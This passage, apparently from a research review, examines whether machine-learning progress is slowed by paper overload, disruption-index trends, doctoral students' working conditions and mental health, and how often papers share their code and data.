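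The theory applies only if researchers depend on reading to discover new ideas. Machine-learning researchers can also discover them through the leaderboards and shared code that Donoho credits for the field's speed. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, accepts the general argument but names deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as exceptions, because a small laboratory can check for itself that they work.

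*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) offers some support for this from 41 million papers across the sciences. It finds that methods papers displace earlier work more often than theory papers, which tend to carry dominant ideas into new topics. It argues that an idea can replace another only if it does the same job better. Benchmarks make it easy to see whether a new method does.

But benchmarks help only ideas that quickly raise a score. An explanation of why a training method works still needs patient readers, so an overload of papers could slow other kinds of progress while systems keep improving.

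The theory also depends on citations reflecting what researchers use, but a paper may cite the Transformer only as background. It depends, too, on where the boundaries between fields are drawn. Chu and Evans acknowledge that progress may happen in specialities smaller than the subjects they studied. A few hundred people working on one problem might keep up with each other's papers no matter how many submissions ICLR receives.

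### An index of disruption

Counting citations to old papers doesn't reveal whether a new paper has replaced them. Researchers use the disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption), to estimate this from the papers that come later:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the new work, three cite it together with its references, and one cites only the references, the index is (6 − 3) / (6 + 3 + 1), or 0.3. It runs from −1, for work that every later paper cites alongside its predecessors, to 1, for work that has apparently made its predecessors unnecessary.

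Chu and Evans found lower scores in larger fields. The second column below gives the share of papers that scored in the top 5% of the whole dataset. The third column is that share multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers published in the year | Share that were highly disruptive | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with 100 times as many papers therefore had nearly seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Although each paper was much less likely to change the field's direction, the field as a whole seems to have changed direction more often. This comparison mixes different fields and years, so it can't show what would happen to any one field if it grew, but it suggests that large fields are less stagnant than they appear from the percentages alone.

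### The dispute over missing references

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption index had fallen steeply across science and technology since 1945, including a drop in the physical sciences from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. Curry and Waltman (2026) explain in *Disruption eruption* that the three concluded science had steadily lost its capacity to produce ground-breaking ideas.

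Vincent Holst and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel responded in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), tracing the decline to database entries with no recorded references. In the worked example, if the database loses the paper's reference list, the three papers that cited both the paper and its references now seem to cite only the paper, and the one that cited only the references drops out of the count. That leaves *a* = 9 and the other counts at zero, so the index rises from 0.3 to 1.

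A few such records can create a trend. Suppose they make up 10% of the papers from an early year and 1% of those from a later one, and all other papers average zero in both years. The overall average then falls by 90%, from 0.10 to 0.01, even though the average for the other papers hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues add that a plotting mistake hid these records in the original charts, although the calculations still included them.

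Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raise a different objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Authors now cite more papers than they used to, so a later paper is more likely to cite one of a paper's references for an unrelated reason. If 20 more papers did so in the worked example, *c* would rise from 1 to 21 and the index would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, although just as many people had stopped citing the older work.

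Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied to Holst's group by reanalysing its dataset after removing every paper without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the records they could check weren't research. The dataset included editorials, obituaries, Dr. Seuss books and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which wouldn't normally list references. Holst's group had opened 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have some. Park and colleagues located 48 of the 100 in the Web of Science, their main source, which listed references for 45 of them.

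After allowing for papers without references and for changes in citation habits, Park and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.082 on the index, less than a quarter of the 0.36 they first reported for the physical sciences. They call the smaller fall large because it is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The two figures cover different fields and come from different calculations, so missing references don't account for the whole difference between them, but both sides are probably partly right.

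The critics have softened their claim too. The final title of their comment, as Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) gives it, says that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. *Nature* published the comment and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. Outsiders can't easily settle the remaining disagreement, because licensing rules kept Park's group from publishing some of the data. Curry and Waltman think the dispute shows that people who study science need to work more openly.

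### A hundred studies and a steady number of breakthroughs

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, and a large majority report a decline. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because Park, Leahey and Funk helped write the list and because many of the studies apply similar indices to the same few databases and may therefore share the same errors.

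The studies that don't rely on citations are more persuasive on that point. They find declining originality in the wording of patents, the features of new cars, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. But these examples also make it harder to blame academic publishing, because the number of papers written can't explain why woodblock prints became less original. Perhaps disruption fades as any tradition matures.

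AI research may be an exception. The inventory includes a study by Tang and others, who found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while the literature was growing rapidly. It also includes one by Cao and Cai, who found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020. Park and colleagues expect young or fast-changing fields to depart from the decline in disruptiveness across science as a whole. If they are right, that overall decline is a poor guide to machine learning.

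A less famous finding of Park, Leahey and Funk's 2023 paper is that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while total output grew. A second analysis in the inventory, by Li and others, had the same result. The share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed.

Both sides can cite this result as support. If a field's output rises from 100,000 papers a year to a million while the number of highly disruptive papers stays at 1,000, a pessimist can argue that ten times the work has produced no additional breakthroughs. An optimist can reply that breakthroughs are as frequent as before and that the 900,000 additional papers may be useful in other ways.

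Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many breakthroughs the field would have made without the extra papers. That number might be lower than the actual one if ideas get harder to find and the extra work made up for it, or higher if the extra papers buried good ideas. The index could also cause the stability, because it measures attention and researchers may be able to follow only so many new directions in a year. If missing references pushed some ordinary old papers into the highly disruptive group, the true number of breakthroughs may have grown.

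### Which ICLR papers changed direction

ICLR publishes its review scores, so researchers can check whether reviewers recognise papers that later redirect research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) studied 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025. The ordinary disruption index worked badly because ICLR papers cite one another too rarely. It covered only 35% of the papers and gave most of those a score near zero or one.

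Huang therefore relied mainly on a newer measure that follows longer chains of citations. A program learns two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each paper, one representing the work that led up to it and the other the work that followed. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so a paper scores highly when later research differs from earlier research. Given one of the most-cited 2% of papers and one other, this measure ranks the most-cited paper higher 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary index.

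Review scores had almost no correlation with the new measure (within 0.005 of zero). Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to reach the top tenth, at 10.3% against 9.5%. This comparison is biased in favor of the rejected papers, because 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared and many of those have no citation record to measure.

The most disruptive papers did not receive lower review scores on average, which is evidence against Chu and Evans's suggestion that overloaded reviewers punish unfamiliar ideas. Reviewers seem neither to favour such papers nor to block them, which fits the weak link between scores and later citations at NeurIPS in 2014.

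There are signs of a narrower bias. Huang classes papers as bridges if they preceded a surge of citations between separate topics. These papers ranked 15 percentile points higher on later influence than on review scores. Reviewers also scored fashionable topics such as text-to-video generation higher than their later influence would justify, and scored quantum machine learning lower. The gap was 59 points among papers that Huang calls recognition-misaligned, but that result is close to circular because Huang put papers in this group for combining high later influence with low or divided review scores.

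The measure can also give a low rank to very influential work that doesn't change a field's direction. It puts an award-winning paper on score-based models, an important step towards today's image generators, in the bottom third because the work that followed stayed close to the work before it.

Huang describes the yearly averages as essentially flat, although submissions grew more than twentyfold. The average fell from a high of 0.823 in 2017 to a low of 0.747 in 2024, a difference of about two-thirds of the typical spread between papers. That looks more like a modest decline than a flat line. However, the 2017 figure is based on fewer than 500 papers, and the 2024 papers have had little time to influence anyone.

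### Are the papers harder to read?

Overload depends on both the number of papers and how long each takes to understand. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. Over that time, the number of papers accepted each year rose from fewer than 100 to about 4,500.

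| | 1987 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease of abstracts (higher is easier) | about 24 | about 13 |
| Acronyms per 100 words of title | 0.33 | 3.21 |
| References per paper | about 11 | about 55 |

Of the acronyms, 89% appeared in fewer than ten papers, compared with 79% across science, so a reader who learns one will rarely need it again. Abstracts in other parts of arXiv also became harder to read, but more slowly than those in machine learning.

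The Flesch score depends only on the length of words and sentences. A word like "regularization" therefore counts as difficult, although every specialist knows it, and a muddled argument in short sentences can still score well. When Rangarajan and Krishnan used six language models to rate the readability of the same abstracts, the ratings were about level until 2022 and higher after that. The models may simply give higher ratings to the smooth prose that AI writing tools produce. Neither method measures how long a researcher needs to understand a paper, which is what the overload theory is about.

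Highly cited papers were slightly easier to read, with the top tenth scoring 2.1 points higher on the Flesch scale than the bottom tenth. Clear writing may attract readers, or strong research groups may have better editors. The difference is small compared with the 11-point fall in scores since 1987.

The longer reference lists also affect the dispute over disruption. Petersen's group would expect the index to fall for mechanical reasons in a literature like that of NeurIPS, where the number of references per paper has grown about fivefold.

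### Passages that resemble earlier papers

In *More of the same?* (September 2026), Doron-Arad and Mossel tried to measure originality from the text of papers. They collected more than 26,000 papers in eight fields, including machine learning, from CORE, an open-access database. For each field and year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years. They kept the number of earlier papers fixed so that a growing literature wouldn't produce more matches simply because it was larger.

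A language model turned 160-word passages into vectors. Two passages counted as a match if their vectors were very similar and they shared at least six distinctive terms. Pairs with an author in common or any identical run of five words were excluded, so the method is designed to find the same content in different wording.

The share of a paper's text with a match averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 1.34% in 2025. In a smaller test on machine learning alone, the share in 2025 was 2.8 times its earlier level, even after removing generic passages. In a separate check on arXiv papers about language processing and machine learning, the share rose similarly, from 0.12% to 0.34%, although the pool of earlier papers did grow in that check.

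Nearly 99% of the text still had no match, so the literature was hardly repeating itself. Size alone also doesn't explain the timing well, because machine learning had been growing for years before the increase began in 2021. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause in the later years, but the increase began before ChatGPT appeared, and Doron-Arad and Mossel don't claim to have identified the cause.

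Passages with similar wording can also express different ideas. As a check, one language model summarised each matched passage in a sentence, and another compared the summaries. The second model classified 614 of 9,943 pairs as expressing essentially the same idea, and the yearly number of such pairs was about three and a half times higher from 2021 onwards than before. Two papers can share an idea in one passage and still make quite different main contributions.

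Only about 5% of the matched pairs of papers had a detectable citation between them. This may be the most relevant result for the overload theory, because authors who can't keep up with the literature would be expected to repeat earlier work without knowing it. But authors also leave common knowledge uncited, so someone would have to check the matched papers by hand to learn how many authors had missed something they needed to read. Huang's ICLR data are evidence against the theory, since they contain very few cases of separate teams making the same advance in the same year. Huang suggests that preprints let researchers see and cite each other's work in time.

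## Do doctoral working conditions hold back research?

Doctoral students do much of the hands-on work in academic machine learning, so if their working conditions make them quit, avoid risky projects or work badly, the field could slow down even if its conferences run well. Evidence that students are unhappy doesn't show that research suffers, because unhappy students can still do excellent work. Researchers know far more about how doctoral students feel than about how those feelings affect their research, and most of the evidence comes from fields other than machine learning.

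### What students say about their doctorates

In May and June 2025 the journal *Nature* surveyed 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries. Powell (2025) reports in *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* that three-quarters were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, up from 62% in 2022. The share ranged from 60% in China to 83% in Brazil. This measure is generous because it includes students who were only moderately satisfied. In the United States 78% were at least moderately satisfied, but only 40% were very or extremely satisfied.

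Students could name several concerns, and those in the United States had different ones from the rest:

| Main concerns | All students | Students in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Financial pressures | 42% | 39% |
| Pressure to publish | 41% | 24% |
| Lack of available funding | 36% | 39% |
| Mental health | 31% | 32% |
| Lack of adequate mentoring | 26% | 23% |
| The political landscape | 21% | 64% |

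American students may worry less about publishing because their programmes rarely require a set number of papers, whereas doctoral students in much of Europe often have to publish before they can submit a thesis. But the American figure covers every science, and students who hope for a research job in machine learning may feel much more pressure than average.

About half of the students saw their supervisor for less than an hour a week. An editorial in Nature (2025) reports that 69% of this group were satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82% of those who had more time. More supervision may make students happier, but students whose projects are going badly may also avoid meetings, and those near the end of a degree may not need many. Limited contact doesn't always mean a poor relationship either. Among American students, 48% had less than an hour a week, yet 76% were satisfied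 with their relationship with their supervisor.

Some students have far worse problems than a lack of time. About 43% of respondents had experienced discrimination or harassment. In around four in ten cases of bullying, the student said the supervisor was responsible, and only 28% of those affected felt able to report it without fear of reprisal. In another survey, of more than 2,600 early-career researchers, 76% thought their supervisor had a moderate to severe impact on their mental health, according to Chemistry World's *Supervisors can make or break wellbeing of early-career researchers, survey finds*.

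Fawcett points out in *More than academia*, a report on British doctoral careers, that *Nature*'s respondents chose to take part and that the survey didn't ask what they studied. Nobody can therefore pick out the machine-learning students. The number of respondents also fell from 6,320 in 2019 to 3,785 in 2025, so reported satisfaction may have changed partly because different kinds of people answered.

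Self-selection can greatly distort a survey. If one student in five is distressed and distressed students are twice as likely to reply, a third of the replies will come from distressed students. A survey can also understate distress, since the busiest students may not have time to reply and those who have quit don't receive it.

For *PhD Student Perspectives on Quality of Life* (2026), University of Michigan staff used a language-processing program to sort 574 written answers from doctoral students by topic and emotion. The program classed between 74% and 94% of the answers on each topic as negative. But two of the three questions went only to students who had changed their adviser or thought about quitting, and the university warns that the answers can't show how common the problems they describe are. The most negative topic, trust in the university, contained only 24 answers, and several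 students had pasted in the same political statement word for word.

The Michigan answers are more useful as descriptions of what goes wrong. Students wrote about stress and well-being in 321 answers and about relationships with advisers in 88. One student had left an adviser who treated them "like a technician". Others worried about the job market, federal funding and stipends that arrived after the rent was due. A companion report found that students' ratings of their own mental health were mostly stable from year to year, except between the first and second years.

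### Questionnaires and medical records

*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, University of Vienna, 2026) is the largest collection of evidence on the subject. It combines 228 samples containing 138,446 people, 97% of them doctoral students, and estimates that 29.9% had elevated psychological distress. Symptoms of depression were two to three times as common as in the general population of the same age, and symptoms of anxiety three to five times as common.

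These figures come from screening questionnaires, which identify people who might have a disorder. A diagnosis requires an examination by a clinician, which only one of the studies included. Average symptoms of depression and anxiety were mild. Only a tenth of the samples had a response rate of at least 45%. The average symptom score was 36 out of 100 in studies that relied on volunteers and about 19 in those that invited everyone or a random sample. This difference is what one would expect if distressed students were more likely to volunteer, though the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

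The analysis by Dreisoerner and colleagues can't rule working conditions in or out as the cause of the distress. They attribute it mainly to the structure of academic careers, because age, gender and other personal characteristics explained little of the variation, but their data only weakly support this. They found no reliable link between distress and the quality of supervision, and no reliable differences between groups of countries with different working conditions for researchers, although American samples reported somewhat less distress than others. These comparisons are crude, since they relate the averages of whole samples and many studies left out the relevant details. The analysis even linked loneliness with slightly less distress.

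*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish national medical records, so it did not rely on volunteers. It followed 3,407 Swedish-born students who began a doctorate between 2009 and 2011. It counted anyone who received a diagnosis or prescription for depression or anxiety during the year.

| Group | Depression | Anxiety |
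|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Master's graduates who didn't start a doctorate | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| General population aged 20–39 | 7.0% | 6.1% |

Doctoral students were therefore slightly less likely to receive treatment than other people their age, but more likely than people with similar education. Many people with symptoms never see a doctor, so the table and the surveys disagree less than they seem to. After adjusting for this and for age, Keloharju and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the students had clinically significant depression, compared with 24% in an earlier synthesis of surveys.

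Because the records begin before the doctorate, they can also show whether it attracts people who are already unwell. The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Before the doctorate, depression rose at the same pace among future students and other master's graduates. The whole gap between the two groups opened during the doctorate, when depression rose faster among the students, by an average of 1.1 percentage points and by 2.4 points in the fifth year.

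A second Swedish team, Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, found much the same thing with a larger group. In *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (2025), students' use of psychiatric medication had risen 40% by the fifth year, then fell as most of them graduated. The 2024 working paper of the same title covers 20,085 students and puts the rise at 2.5 percentage points, or about one extra student in 40. For comparison, the sudden death of a parent raised medication use by 28%, or three percentage points, but only for about a year.

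Greater willingness to see a doctor probably doesn't fully explain the increase, because hospital admissions for mental disorders also rose after the start of the doctorate, and people have less choice about those. Prescriptions for most other kinds of drugs rose much less. The two Swedish studies aren't independent, since they draw on many of the same records, but together they are good evidence that the doctorate itself harms some students' health.

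The evidence is less clear about which part of the doctorate does the harm. The increase in psychiatric medication was about as large among students with an employment contract as among those living on a scholarship, which suggests that insecure contracts are not the main cause. The increase was also not consistently larger in programmes with stronger students or more international recruitment, which are presumably more competitive. In Oscarsson's *Sharp increase in psychiatric medication among PhD students*, Bergvall says the team still hopes to work out the mechanism.

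The Swedish results may also not apply well to machine learning. Depression was about as common in the hard sciences, which include computing, as in other subjects. The doctorate raised anxiety by 1.6 percentage points more in the hard sciences, but this was one of two significant differences in 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one. Most Swedish doctoral students are employees with paid parental leave and a right to change supervisor. The smaller study's main results exclude international students, who earn most of the computing doctorates in the United States. A separate analysis of international students found no clear effect, but the sample was small.

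### A doctorate with well-paid exits

Computing students have better job prospects than many other scientists. The Computing Research Association collects data on students and graduates from North American departments each year in its Taulbee Survey. In an earlier round, more than a quarter of the doctorates were in artificial intelligence or machine learning (Inside Higher Ed, 2024), so the survey's totals describe machine-learning students only roughly.

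The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* gives the first jobs of people who earned doctorates in the United States in 2024–25. Where departments knew the outcome, 61.7% of graduates had gone to industry, 32.2% had stayed in academia and 0.7% were unemployed. Departments didn't know the outcome for 578 of the 2,093 graduates, some of whom may have been struggling. But even if one in ten of those 578 had no job, overall unemployment would be only about 3%.

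In departments that reported every year, the recent shift of new graduates towards academia had mostly reversed by 2025. The share going into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. The shift may have been a response to a few years of weak hiring by companies.

Pay is much higher outside universities. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), the median salary for computing research jobs in 2023 was $170,000 in industry and $110,000 in academia. The academic salary covers nine months, so a professor who found summer funding at the same rate would earn about $147,000. Students earn far less. The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, for example, paid a stipend of $37,000 in 2025.

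A student with a good chance of a $170,000 job is in a much less precarious position than one who must find a permanent university post or leave research. British universities had 110,455 doctoral students in 2024–25 but only 52,220 staff on research-only contracts. Fawcett found that 52% of British respondents to *Nature*'s survey worried about a lack of research jobs. In computing, however, American universities that concentrate on teaching can't fill all their posts. Those openings may be little comfort to a student who wants to lead a research group, and the prospect of a well-paid job in five years doesn't help students cover their rent during the doctorate.

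The doctorate also takes a long time. People who earned doctorates in computer and information science from American universities in 2023 had started graduate school a median of seven years earlier, down from 7.8 years in 2018. These figures include any master's degree and breaks, so they exceed the length of a typical doctoral programme.

International students have fewer alternatives when working conditions are poor. People on temporary visas earned 58% of American computing doctorates in 2022, up from 51% in 2012. The National Academies point out that these graduates struggle to get work visas for industry, especially at small companies, and can't take government jobs that require citizenship. An international student who loses their place may also have to leave the country, which makes it riskier to quarrel with a supervisor.

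The survey's doctoral tables cover enrolment, degrees and jobs, but not stipends, working hours or the number of students who leave. The nearest figures on hours come from *Nature*'s survey of students in all sciences, and they reflect students' views of their university's culture, not the hours they worked. In that survey, 58% of students in the United States and 68% of those in China said their university had a long-hours culture.

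### Fewer places after the funding cuts

American funding cuts may be changing who can start a doctorate. The National Science Foundation made fewer new grants, and in April 2025 it offered 1,000 graduate fellowships, roughly half the usual number, before adding 500 in June. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 15% fewer students began computer-science doctorates that autumn than a year earlier.

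A lack of interest doesn't explain the fall. At the departments that reported every year, applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, although one person may apply to many departments. The National Academies had found that computing programmes would take more students if they had the money and the professors to train them. Visa problems probably also kept some students away. The Computing Research Association lists them among the likely causes of falling enrolment in computer science as a whole, but doesn't estimate how much of the doctoral decline came from visas and how much from lost funding.

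The effect on research will take years to appear. The same departments awarded a record number of computer-science doctorates in 2024–25 because large cohorts had started several years earlier. Smaller intakes in 2025 would reduce the number of graduates mainly around 2030. More applicants for fewer places could have a faster effect by encouraging undergraduates to publish papers to stand out.

### Do better conditions produce better research?

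To find out whether working conditions hold back research, researchers need to compare similar people whose conditions differed for reasons unrelated to their talent. Simple comparisons can mislead. Fellowship winners usually publish more than other students, but they might have done so without the fellowship, because committees chose them for their promise.

In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants for US National Institutes of Health fellowships between 1980 and 2000 who had similar scores but fell on opposite sides of the funding cutoff. A fellowship led to about one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Many of the unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere, so the study compares a fellowship with the next-best option rather than with no support.

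The extra paper is evidence that money helps young researchers publish more, but not necessarily that it helps them make more progress. The fellows were also biomedical researchers who had already finished their doctorates.

The best evidence on supervisors comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities in 1933. Some mathematics departments lost their leading researchers and others lost nobody. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Fabian Waldinger compared how doctoral students' results changed in the two kinds of department. Having professors who were one standard deviation better, judged by their own research, raised a student's chance of publishing the thesis in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10.

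Mathematics, like theoretical machine learning, needs little equipment, so Waldinger's result may carry over better than one from biology. But Waldinger measured how accomplished the professors were, and a famous professor may have little time for students. So the result suggests that who trains a student matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that an extra hour of supervision a week would improve the student's research.

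The editorial in Nature cites a National Academies report, which observed that researchers who invest time in their students tend to lead more productive groups. Good mentoring could explain this, but it could also be that productive groups attract better students and need less of the supervisor's time for fundraising.

Poor working conditions could slow progress by driving doctoral students out, making them cautious or harming their work. Each possibility requires different evidence.

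### Students who leave

Dreisoerner and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 50% of doctoral candidates across all fields leave before they graduate. Some leave because of bad conditions, some because research doesn't suit them and some because they get a better offer.

In *Behind the graduate mental health crisis in science* (2024), Busch, Wiesenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,161 American graduate students who identified as having anxiety or depression. Students with severe depression had more than five times the odds of having considered leaving than students with mild depression. For severe anxiety, the odds were about three times those for mild anxiety. Students with severe depression were also more likely to have changed supervisor. Of all the students with depression who had changed supervisor, 69% thought it had lengthened their degree.

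Students who think about leaving don't necessarily leave, and the survey can't establish whether the depression or the thoughts of leaving came first. A failing project might also cause both. Most respondents studied biology, chemistry, physics or geosciences, where the alternatives to academia differ from those in computing.

If 30 of 100 doctoral students leave after two years and the rest take five, those who leave account for about 15% of the total time, and some of their work will already have led to papers or code. How much research the field loses also depends on where they go. In machine learning, a student who leaves for a company may continue the same research with far more computing power. Their later results may go unpublished, but the technology may still improve.

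Poor conditions therefore plausibly increase departures, but there is little evidence that those departures slow machine-learning research. The strongest case would involve students who leave research altogether because of bad supervision. The job figures cover only people who finished their doctorates, so they don't show how many such students there are.

### Students who avoid risk

Busch's survey offers some direct support for the idea that distress makes students cautious. Some respondents reported that anxiety led them to avoid risks in a way that harmed their research, and doctoral students were more likely to report this than master's students. However, these are the students' own explanations of their behaviour, and everyone in the survey had anxiety or depression, so there was no comparison group of students with neither.

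Studies of established researchers suggest that security encourages people to take risks, as the Howard Hughes investigators seem to have done. In *Tenure and research trajectories* (2025), Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines and found that they did more novel work after they gained tenure, but that this work produced fewer highly cited papers. Their publication rate usually peaked just before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology but fell in fields such as mathematics.

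Age could also explain these results, since tenure comes at a particular age and researchers might become more adventurous or less productive as they get older anyway. The results still fit both the view that people hold back unusual projects until their jobs are safe and Gross and Bergstrom's warning that job security may weaken the incentive to work hard. If doctoral students resembled tenured professors, longer funding would bring more novelty but fewer papers and citations.

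Good jobs in industry could make machine-learning students more willing than other students to take on ambitious projects. Students whose projects fail can still earn high salaries, so failure does less harm to their careers than it would in a field with few jobs outside universities. This is true only if companies will hire people without a list of successful papers. If the best research teams look for NeurIPS papers, as universities do, students again have reason to choose projects that will produce them. A failed project is an even greater risk for international students who need a job offer before their visas run out.

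The case for this effect is reasonable but indirect. A good test would follow machine-learning students who narrowly won or missed a multi-year fellowship and compare the projects they chose, including the ones that failed. Publication records alone would miss much of the difference, because failed projects often produce no papers.

### Students who work less well

Students who stay and attempt difficult projects may still do worse work because they are unwell. In Busch and colleagues' survey, most students with anxiety said it made them avoid research tasks. Those with depression mainly reported a lack of motivation and focus. Students without stable finances were more likely to report such effects.

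Some students thought anxiety improved their work by making them pay closer attention to detail, though others found that the extra care took too much time. In machine learning, the same habit might lead one student to catch a serious bug and another to spend weeks tuning a detail that doesn't matter.

The respondents also described how research affected their health. Harsh criticism and unreasonable expectations did the most harm, while progress and emotional support helped. Failed experiments can therefore make a student depressed, and depression can then make the next experiment harder to finish. Either better supervision or an easier project might break this cycle.

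The Swedish records provide good evidence that doctorates harm some students' health, and at least some of those students very likely do less research as a result. The size of the loss is much less certain. Suppose a student who becomes ill loses a fifth of a year's work. If the doctorate makes an extra 2.5% of students ill, as the rise in medication by the fifth year might suggest, the group loses 0.5% of its work that year. If it makes an extra 15% ill, which is closer to the gap that questionnaires suggest, the group loses 3%.

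Nobody has measured the one-fifth figure, and doubling it would double the losses. Medication may also help some students get back to normal work. But the calculation suggests that a serious problem for students need not slow the field much, especially when better software or an extra year's growth in student numbers can raise output by more than a few per cent. The damage to research would be greater if distress mainly affected the students with the most original projects, or if one bullying supervisor made a whole laboratory afraid to report failed experiments.

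## How much code and data do machine-learning papers share?

The critics' third complaint is that researchers share too little of their code and data. Three recent studies put the share of papers with public code in 2024 at about 20%, 50% and 69%. The figures differ mostly because the studies looked in different places and accepted different evidence of sharing.

### What another team can check

Researchers can release several parts of a machine-learning experiment. Training code fits a model to data and produces the model's weights. Test code runs the trained model on new examples, and evaluation code scores the model's answers against the correct ones. Researchers also keep logs of their settings and of how the model's errors changed during training.

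| What authors release | What another team can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and data | Whether training the model again gives a similar result | How many attempts the authors made before the published one |
| Weights and test code | Whether the model gets the reported score | What data the authors trained it on |
| The model's answers and evaluation code | Whether the authors calculated the score correctly | Whether the answers really came from that model |
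| Logs | Whether the reported numbers match a record of the training run | Whether test examples leaked into the training data |

Sharing training code and data allows the most thorough check, but other researchers may lack the computing power to repeat the training. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) suggest that authors at least submit their logs, their model's answers and their evaluation code, which rarely contain trade secrets. In a small trial, five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes to check a short evaluation script and up to an hour for a longer one. The proposal would mainly catch mistakes, since a determined cheat could still forge the answers.

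### Three ways of counting

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Paper2Code*, which introduces an AI system that writes code from papers. They searched the abstracts of papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 for links to GitHub, the website where most researchers publish their code, and 19.5% of the abstracts contained one.

Hicsonmez's group studied 55,377 papers published from 2021 to 2025 at the same three conferences and two on computer vision, CVPR and ICCV. Their software extracted the links from each full paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the authors' own code. The software then tried to download the linked repository, or collection of files, and the language model searched it for training code, test code and weights.

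The highest figure comes from Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. A paper counted as sharing code if its authors linked to the code, stated clearly that they were releasing it or included it in supplementary files. Promises to release code later did not count. The researchers did not check whether the links worked.

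The first three rows below cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. The last covers experimental papers at Coakley's five conferences that year.

| What the researchers counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A GitHub link in the abstract (Seo and colleagues) | 20% |
| A repository that downloaded successfully (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | 62% |
| A repository containing training or test code (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | 49% |
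| A link, release statement or supplementary code (Coakley and colleagues) | 69% |

Searching abstracts therefore misses more than half of the papers with working code, because most authors put the link elsewhere.

The gap between 49% and 69% has several causes. Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers, which made up 6% of the total in 2024. If none of those shared code, the figure for all papers would be 65%. Many links also don't lead to usable code. At the three conferences in 2024, about a quarter of the links that Hicsonmez's group tried didn't produce a repository, and a fifth of the repositories they downloaded contained neither training nor test code. Some held only a short note, and the group mentions year-old repositories still marked "code coming soon".

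Both studies' counts also contain errors. Coakley's group labelled 160 papers by hand, and the error rates they report imply that the model classified 81 of them as sharing code when only 74 did. Hicsonmez's group would miss code uploaded only as a supplementary file. The evidence suggests that about half of recent papers come with code that a stranger can find and download, and that somewhat more have code available in some form.

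Papers at machine-learning conferences still share code much more often than papers in some neighbouring fields. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 3,967 open-access biomedical articles that developed or tested statistical and machine-learning prediction models. Only 12.2% shared their code.

### Using open data and sharing new data

Coakley and colleagues found that 91% of experimental papers used at least one open dataset in 2024, up from 68% in 2014. The share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

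But a paper could meet the data standard by using a well-known public collection of images that somebody else had released years earlier. The 91% therefore shows that outsiders can get at least some of the data behind most papers, but not how often researchers release the data they collect themselves.

There is less evidence on new data, and it is less encouraging. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) looked at 200 papers that applied machine learning in various fields. In 45 of them, the authors had recruited people to label new training data, and only five of those linked to the labeled data. The sample is small and is not drawn from the top machine-learning conferences, where a new dataset may be a paper's main contribution.

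Collecting new data may not help a paper get accepted. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists that authors filled in when submitting papers to language-processing conferences. The 44% of submissions with new data were 5% less likely to be accepted than the others.

### Did sharing fall in 2025?

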